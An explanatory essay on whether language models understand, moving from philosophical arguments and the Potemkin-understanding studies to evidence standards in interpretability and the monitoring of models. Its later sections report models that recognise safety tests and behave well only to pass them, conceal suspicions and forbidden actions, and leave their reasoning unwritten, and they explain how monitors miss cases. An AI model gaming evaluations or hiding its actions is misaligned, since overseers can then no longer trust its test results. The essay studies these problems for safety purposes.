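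The second reply fails when the domain is small enough. The clock-face addition network handles only 12,769 possible sums, so a file containing all the answers would match it on every question. No behavioural test could distinguish the two, although the network calculates its answers and the file stores them. Anyone who thinks the network is a better candidate for understanding addition accepts Block's point that understanding depends partly on how the answers are produced.

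### Could any program understand?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were claiming by the late 1970s that computers already understood some natural language. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) replied that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality, the property of being about something. He imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with written rules for answering Chinese messages. People outside might take the answers for those of a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands none of them. Critics answered that the whole room might understand even if the person doesn't. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rules and still not know any Chinese.

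SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, summarises the wider point by saying that a model of a mind is not a mind, just as a model of the weather is not the weather. The usual reply is that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, because calculating only requires getting from the inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps, whatever carries them out. A simulated storm is not a real storm, because storms require moving air and water.

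The dispute is about whether a program that simulates understanding actually understands, as a program that simulates addition actually adds, or only models understanding, as a weather program models a storm. Searle thinks understanding depends on causal features of the brain that a program doesn't reproduce. If he is right, no discovery about activations could show understanding, because even a perfect account of the mechanism would be an account of a program. Internal evidence can settle whether a model understands only if some programs understand and others don't, and the difference lies in how they work.

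### Three kinds of understanding

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz defend a view of this sort in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Main evidence |
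|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Recall of facts, and the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | The circuit for clock-face addition |

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the model uses the feature to produce its output. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, but such an extreme value could have effects that the feature never has in normal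 use.

They describe two pathways that Claude 3.5 uses to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One responds to words such as "plays" and promotes sports in general. The other responds to the name, promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Facts like this one stay the same, whereas the Othello network has to update its representation of the board after every move.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection to the Othello case. A climate model has no variable for the jet stream, but a classifier could find the jet stream in the simulated winds. According to the objection, nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so we have no more reason to say that the network understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board from the network, that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that editing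 the network's representation of the board changes its moves. They admit that the second finding is weaker evidence, because earlier researchers had seen a fainter version of it with random projections of the moves.

The edits are the best of these replies, but they don't fully answer the objection, because moving the simulated jet stream would change the simulated weather too. A better answer may be that training shaped the network's board for choosing legal moves, while the jet stream has no function in the climate model. Beckmann and Queloz mention a related theory, in which a feature has the function of representing something because training selected it for that, so using it for anything else counts as a mistake.

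They also point out that a version of the network trained on championship games takes more of the board into account when choosing a move. They connect this with grasping how parts depend on one another, which many philosophers consider a hallmark of understanding. But the championship network is the one that failed Vafa and colleagues' tests of whether it treats equivalent positions alike, so a network can evidently be sensitive to the whole board and still have a poor grasp of the rules.

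The addition circuit is their example of principled understanding. It replaces thousands of memorised sums with one method, which also gives the right answer for sums the network has never seen. This holds whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. They don't count induction heads as principled understanding. An induction head is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence, so that "Michael" leads to "Jordan" if it did so earlier in the text. The method works for any words, but it doesn't bring facts under a principle.

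A difficulty for this account is that a pocket calculator also has a general method for addition. Beckmann and Queloz could say that the network learned its method in training, while an engineer built the calculator's method into it. But an engineer could also compile the addition circuit directly into a new network, as Tracr does with short programs. The compiled network would do the same sums in the same way. If only the trained network understands, then understanding depends on how the network was made, and examining the finished network cannot reveal it. If both understand, it is hard to deny that the calculator does too. Someone with a graded view might accept this and say that the calculator has a very narrow kind of understanding, though the word then adds little to a description of the mechanism.

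### Many mechanisms at once

A language model can also have a good mechanism and fail to use it. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and general methods that run in parallel. In one example, researchers found a circuit that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

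Researchers can partly separate the mechanisms for recall from those for reasoning. Merullo and co-workers removed weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically. This suggests that at least some of the reasoning doesn't depend on stored answers.

People use shortcuts too. Psychologists have long known, for example, that people judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. Beckmann and Queloz respond that people can notice their shortcuts, override them and look for simpler explanations that cover more cases. They think models lack this drive and so deserve less trust. They also distinguish methods fixed during training from the ability to find a new principle when a new problem requires one, and they consider language models weaker at the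 latter. The proofs of 2026 make this second doubt hard to maintain as a general claim, at least for mathematics.

### Models that define a concept and misapply it

If several mechanisms handle the same concept, a model might explain it well but use it badly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for this pattern. It first explains why exams work for people. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus, so one question reveals the mistake.

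They write the correct interpretation of a concept as f* and call a minimal set of questions S a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for every question x in S implies that f = f*

A person who passes the keystone must therefore understand the concept. But a model might misinterpret concepts in ways no person does, and so could pass the keystone without understanding the concept.

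To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to classify, generate and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. In a separate test, models generated examples and later judged whether these fitted the concept. The researchers doubled the error rates for classifying and self-judgement so that guessing would score 1, but the table gives ordinary percentages.

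| Model | Classifying errors | Generating errors | Editing errors | Disagreement with own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

A model can evidently be consistent and still wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, was nearly always consistent with itself but made more editing errors than DeepSeek-V3.

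A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticises the study for having no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The post also objects to the doubled scores, but it halves every column, and the paper's table says only the classification scores were doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and later performance improved only modestly. These are reasonable responses, but they don't show how many errors people would make. Some of the psychology examples were Reddit posts that experts had labelled, and even well-informed people might disagree about those.

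The models in the study are now several generations old, and results from 2026 are mixed. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests knowledge of expert investors' methods. In its pilot, GPT-4o-era models scored 16 points lower on questions that required following procedures than on questions that required stating knowledge. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5, scored 1.6 to 4 points higher on the procedural questions. On a stricter measure, though, the best models scored only 0.77 on those questions, compared with more than 0.9 on the overall score.

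*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger gap in a Llama model, which recognised what characters in stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time but applied this correctly only 27.5% of the time. On another set of stories the gaps were at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising. The researchers also recovered part of the lost performance by posing the task differently. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models could tell when someone had used a term in the wrong context, but couldn't reliably judge definitions and sometimes rejected correct ones.

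Newer models still show gaps between knowing a concept and applying it, but the gaps vary with the model and the task. Internal evidence could help explain them. If a model uses one representation of "haiku" both to define haikus and to write them, altering that representation should change both the definition and the poems. If only the definition changes, the model probably handles the two tasks separately, so a correct definition would be weak evidence of how well it writes haikus.

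### Do people meet the same standard?

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* mentions a trick question in a school mathematics test that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. People get it wrong too, and nobody concludes that they don't understand arithmetic. Psychologists distinguish competence (what someone can do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording. A model may similarly fail because of the prompt's format. Comparisons between people and models can also be uneven when only the people get instructions and practice.

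The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related mistake "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar tests, where researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model but excuse people's errors as slips.

Comparisons between models and people can depend heavily on the test conditions. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, gave seven models and 400 people the same questions about simple statements. The people did better, and the researchers concluded that models don't understand language as people do. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reused the statements but prevented some of the people from rereading them. Those people did no better than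 the models. People and models also had particular trouble with the same kind of statement, those about actions that may be mutual, such as kissing. The 2025 researchers consider a single reading more natural, but a transformer can refer back to the whole text while it answers, so preventing rereading may put people at a disadvantage. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the models' original errors were of a kind people also make than that models and people understand equally well.

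A stronger form of the complaint is that we credit people with understanding without examining their brains. We can do this because we already know that people have similar brains, learn in similar ways and can't memorise most of the internet. In an invented example, 90% of students who understand a concept can define it, as can 10% of those who don't. A correct definition then has a likelihood ratio of 9. For models trained on thousands of definitions, the figures might be 95% and 80%, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. The same answer is much weaker evidence of understanding in a model, so it is reasonable to look for other evidence, including inside the model.

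This justifies examining a model's mechanisms, but not requiring them to be tidy. Nobody has shown that a person who understands grammar or arithmetic has a single neat circuit for it. A mix of shortcuts and general methods should therefore count against a model only where it makes the model fail.

### Knowing every weight

Researchers can also have a complete record of a network's mechanism without understanding the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can define an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, anyone with the files can inspect its millions of weights and every step of its calculations. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how the network distinguished a cat from a dog.

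Lillicrap and Kording think the difficulty is that some abilities have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list would leave out many rules that matter. The ability to recognise everyday things is probably even harder to describe briefly, because much of what people know about the world doesn't follow from anything simpler. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that has learned thousands of such facts has to store them somewhere. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest studying what is compact, such as the network's design, its goal and its learning rule.

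Their argument is strong against the idea that a short description could replace a whole language model. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, which can leave out unrelated things the model has learned, such as facts about balloons. Knowing the learning rule doesn't replace those explanations, because the same training can produce two addition networks that use different frequencies. Researchers still have to examine the trained network.

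How far a network can be simplified also depends on the network. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this works for brains, where each cell may be unique. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an easier case, an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers can therefore describe its state, and researchers may be able to find them without measuring every neuron. The paper still treats what it means to understand such fully known networks as an open question.

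### Control without insight

Understanding a system takes more than being able to simulate it, although some neuroscientists equate the two. Anyone can get a perfect simulation of an artificial network by copying its files, without understanding how the network works. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how every neuron of the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs and building a simulation from the results. In this proposal, a validated simulation is only the first step, and researchers would then experiment on it to learn what each part does.

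The philosopher Johannes Lenhard describes a similar problem in climate science in a section of *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker). Scientists build complex models to understand the climate, but the more they add, the harder the models become to understand. Lenhard calls this the dilemma of growth. One hope is to join small, well-understood models, but modellers adjust the parts to suit one another, which makes it unclear which part is responsible for a result.

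Lenhard contrasts two ideas of understanding. In the first, we understand a planet's orbit because we can derive it from the law of gravity and the starting conditions. In the second, a chess player understands an opponent when she correctly expects the next move, whatever the opponent is thinking. Climate modellers have some of each. They can derive parts of a model's behaviour from physics, and long practice gives them a feel for which adjustment will produce which effect. Lenhard calls this familiarity pragmatic understanding and considers it weaker than the traditional kind. He doesn't recommend it as the goal of climate science, and he warns that if scientists redefine understanding as whatever their methods achieve, the word becomes trivial.

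Many people who work with language models have this pragmatic understanding. They know which prompts help, and researchers who turn up the bridge feature know that Claude will talk about the bridge. This knowledge is useful, but it comes from experience with familiar conditions. Without some idea of why an adjustment works, nobody can predict where it will stop working.

A full record of a network's activity doesn't show which parts of that activity matter. For the addition network, the record of each sum is a long list of activations. According to the explanation, the answer to every sum depends on only ten directions in that activity. Researchers can rerun the network as often as they like, but they need an explanation like this to know which runs would be informative.

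The explanation is also slightly less accurate than the record, as Nanda and colleagues found when they put their formulas into the network. In exchange, they got an account that a person can follow and apply to new cases. Explanations of larger models will probably lose more accuracy, and how much loss is acceptable depends on what people want to do with the explanation.

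## What evidence should be required before a claim is relied on?

A company deciding whether to release a model needs much stronger evidence than a researcher choosing the next experiment, who can act on a hunch. In 2026, several groups proposed standards for interpretability research, covering the words researchers use, the assumptions behind their experiments, and what happens to a finding after publication.

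### Do the words match the experiment?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung covers claims that two things occur together, and the middle rung covers claims about what happens when someone changes one of them. The top rung covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a model that gave a harmful answer would have refused if one activation had been different.

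Evidence for a weaker claim isn't enough to establish a stronger one. A probe that predicts refusals is evidence that the activations correlate with refusal. If adding a direction to the activations increases refusals, that is evidence that the direction can cause them. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might produce refusals too.

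Joshi and colleagues studied how often published claims go beyond their evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, label 186 claims from 50 papers, rating each claim's method and wording on a three-rung scale. For wording, "correlates with" counted as the lowest rung, "causally affects" as the middle, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the top. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than their method. The figure fell to 47% when the researchers excused claims that overstated their evidence only through a conventional verb or the word "the".

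These figures depend heavily on the labelling. When seven language models relabelled the claims, all seven agreed on which rung the wording belonged to for only 34% of them. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, this time worked from a fixed prompt and found a gap in 41.9% of claims. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", which its audit puts on the top rung and its checklist for authors puts on the lowest.

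The border between the upper two rungs is also less clear for neural networks than in medicine. A doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. This matters because 76 of the 99 gaps were a single rung, typically an intervention described in the language of the top rung. The other 23 are more worrying because they present observations as if they had revealed a mechanism. They make up nearly two-thirds of the 36 claims that rested on observation alone, though some of these classifications may depend on how one reads "encodes".

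A result can be true even when a paper overstates it. One paper in the sample described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Its methods couldn't show that much, but several other groups had replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues say their audit measures how readers might misunderstand claims, not whether the claims are true.

This standard would have ruled out claiming that a language model has a map of the world just because a linear probe can read coordinates from it. But it would still allow the claim "erasing this direction changes the explanation" for one of the Llama models Eftekharizadeh tested, because the claim is true and properly worded. In that model, Eftekharizadeh found that erasing directions fitted to scrambled labels had most of the same effect.

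Applying the standard takes little money or time unless the author has to run new experiments. Labelling the claims with eight models cost about $139, and an author could fill in the seven-item checklist in an afternoon. But the author may need new experiments to properly answer two of the items, which are about the alternatives the author has not ruled out and how the author tested whether the result is robust.

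### Which assumptions does the claim rest on?

Even when a claim is carefully worded, researchers need to explain why their experiment supports it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow this rule from economics. An economist who compares the wages of people who took a training course with those of people who didn't has to explain why the two groups would otherwise have earned the same. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but they state them openly.

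Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to state whether a claim is causal, how the experiment identifies the cause, and what assumptions this requires. Authors should test each main assumption, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed.

A claim about a circuit found by patching depends on the assumptions that the circuit includes every route to the behaviour, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the chosen score measures the behaviour in question. Many papers report only how well the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, but a circuit can score highly even when one of these assumptions is false.

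Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of score can change which components look important. In an invented example, component A raises the log-odds of the right answer by 2 on prompts where the model would otherwise give that answer a probability of 98%. Component B raises them by 1 on prompts where the probability would be 50%. A's effect is twice B's in log-odds but much smaller in probability, because A raises the probability only from 98% to 99.7%, while B raises it from 50% to 73%.

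Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, most of them well known. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. The two papers that distinguished the score from the causal claim were both about how interpretability methods fail.

Lin and Liu then had two people label 30 papers. Again, none had a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. This larger audit is weak evidence, because the labellers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. A section on assumptions would normally be in the body of a paper, so the labellers couldn't tell whether it was missing. They also agreed on how well papers disclosed their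 assumptions only 57% of the time. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the labelling rules may have been unclear instead.

The rule might have helped with the circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. If its discoverers had listed the assumption that patching does not activate a dormant route, readers would have known to check it. Makelov and colleagues showed a year later that patching can do this. Lin and Liu criticise the circuit paper for not dealing with the problem. That seems harsh, since the paper came out before Makelov and colleagues described it. Authors can't list assumptions they haven't thought of, and listing an assumption doesn't test it.

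Sparse autoencoders are a better case for the rule. An author who says an autoencoder has found a network's own features would have to state the assumption that those features aren't just one of many possible sets. In 2025, Leask and co-workers tested this assumption by training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

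Stating that assumption takes a paragraph, but testing it requires training at least one more autoencoder, so authors may state it without testing it. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from those written only to meet a requirement.

### Who checks a finding after publication?

Makelov and Leask made their discoveries after the work they cast doubt on had appeared. Lan and colleagues want a system for collecting such corrections. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks had learned to combine operations such as reorderings of a list. One paper explained the networks' method in terms of matrices, and the other in terms of subsets of the reorderings. A third paper later found that each was partly right, and that differences in their research methods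 had made their conclusions hard to compare.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, failed replications, criticisms and small follow-up results to published work at any time. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines, which anyone could challenge. The system would also record which experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on, so if someone overturned a result, researchers could find everything that relied on it.

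This would have helped readers of the Clock and Pizza study, who might never find the separate paper that disputed it two years later. But a platform might not have settled the conflict over reorderings any sooner, since that took a new analysis as well as discussion.

The platform would need continuing work, unlike a checklist. Someone would have to run it, and researchers would have to spend time checking other people's results, which usually earns them little credit. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active participation, and say that nobody should trust its guidelines until people have tried them in practice.

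### Is it enough that a method works?

These proposals are meant to make claims about mechanisms more reliable, but some researchers doubt that finding the full mechanism should be the goal. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. It recommends starting with large-scale patterns in a model's representations and behaviour instead of its smallest parts.

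*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to a partly similar view through experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. It later concluded that this measure had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected probes built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't.

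The team now wants research to be grounded in a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would show real progress towards the final goal. It thinks reverse-engineering whole networks is still far out of reach, though it doesn't claim that attempts to do so are useless or should stop. It also thinks that very incomplete explanations have already helped with safety.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that important discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to provide one. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, practical steps.

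Joshi and colleagues object more specifically that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Their example is also the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data. The team found that failure by testing for it, so its approach can expose such problems when the right test is available.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers stop trying to understand models once practical scores decide which work survives. It argues that tools such as natural language autoencoders fail at both understanding and practical use, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may invent the thought that a monitor is looking for. Invented thoughts are a real problem, but calling these tools failures seems too harsh, since similar translators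 have revealed planted secrets and guessing could not explain their success.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's, leaves room for explaining a single behaviour, which may be all that a safety decision requires.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

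People can learn less from what newer models write down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Tools that translate activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

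People can rely on a method without knowing why it works when they soon find out whether it worked. For example, a company that uses a monitor to find suspicious transcripts can investigate them and count the mistakes. But a decision to release a model depends on how the model will behave in conditions that tests only partly reproduce, so it matters more to know why a method works and when it might stop working.

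### One claim put to three uses

Nanda's team based its argument partly on a case in which a model recognised that it was being tested. Nanda also opened the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

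This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents recognition of a test, because disturbing a model's activations could cause bad behaviour for other reasons. To check, researchers could instead subtract directions of the same size fitted to scrambled labels. The 8% is also not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, since the change removed only part of the recognition and the situations were still tests.

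In a later case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text before the model's release. They found descriptions suggesting that it sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose also applies to the claim "this model recognises that it is being tested", which people might use in three ways.

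| Use | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A few probe readings or descriptions that point to recognition; the number of runs searched to find them; an experiment that could prove the idea wrong | A wasted experiment |
| Flagging transcripts for people to read | The monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate on realistic runs; a comparison with a monitor that reads only the text; checks on a sample of unflagged runs; new measurements for each new model | Wasted reading time and missed cases |
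| Supporting a release decision | Everything needed for flagging; interventions that beat matched controls; agreement between methods that could fail in different ways; successful detection of recognition that researchers planted on purpose; review by outsiders | An unsafe model in wide use, or a safe one held back |

A monitor can be good enough for flagging runs in which a model recognises a test, even if it doesn't detect the recognition itself. It might respond to artificial-sounding prompts instead, which works as long as those prompts are also the ones that make the model suspect a test. If developers write more realistic tests, the monitor may miss cases in which the model still recognises them. This is one reason to keep measuring the monitor's accuracy and to check some of the runs it didn't flag.

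A company deciding whether to release a model needs much stronger evidence to rely on the claim that the model did not recognise its tests than on the claim that it did. Signs of recognition give the company a reason to distrust good results, and even modest evidence may justify a delay. A monitor's failure to find recognition means little unless the company has shown that the monitor would have detected it.

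Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on such tests. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations, given the results of its alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". If it is, good results are weaker evidence that the models are safe.

### How often is an alarm right?

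The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitors can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review, but warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Even if we knew a monitor's accuracy exactly, most of its alarms could still be false.

In an invented example, a company monitors a model in ordinary use, where it suspects that it is being tested in 1 run out of 10,000. The monitor catches 90% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 1% of other runs. In a million runs there are 100 cases, so we get

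correct alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The monitor could still be useful for flagging runs for people to review. They would need to read about 112 flagged transcripts to find each case, compared with about 10,000 picked at random. At five minutes per transcript, reading 112 takes about nine hours, which a company might accept for a serious problem. But a suspicion the model never mentions may not show in the transcript, so people may also need to rerun some prompts with the signs of a test removed.

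The same alarm is far too weak for a verdict on a particular run, because there is still a 99% chance that the model suspected nothing. Suppose a second monitor, equally accurate and completely independent, also raises an alarm. The odds then become

90 × 90 / 9,999 ≈ 0.81 to 1

which is a probability of only about 45%. Two monitors that read the same activations are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be lower.

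The company can't even tell from the number of alarms whether there are any cases. In this example, the monitor raises 10,089 alarms per million runs. If the false-alarm rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, it would raise 10,100 with no cases at all. To distinguish these situations, the company would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. Testing the monitor on 10,000 runs known not to be cases would still leave that rate uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

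An alarm is much more reliable when what it detects is common. If the model recognises half of its safety tests and the monitor has the same catch and false-alarm rates during testing, about 99% of the monitor's alarms will be right. The company would then know which test results to distrust, but it would still have to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.
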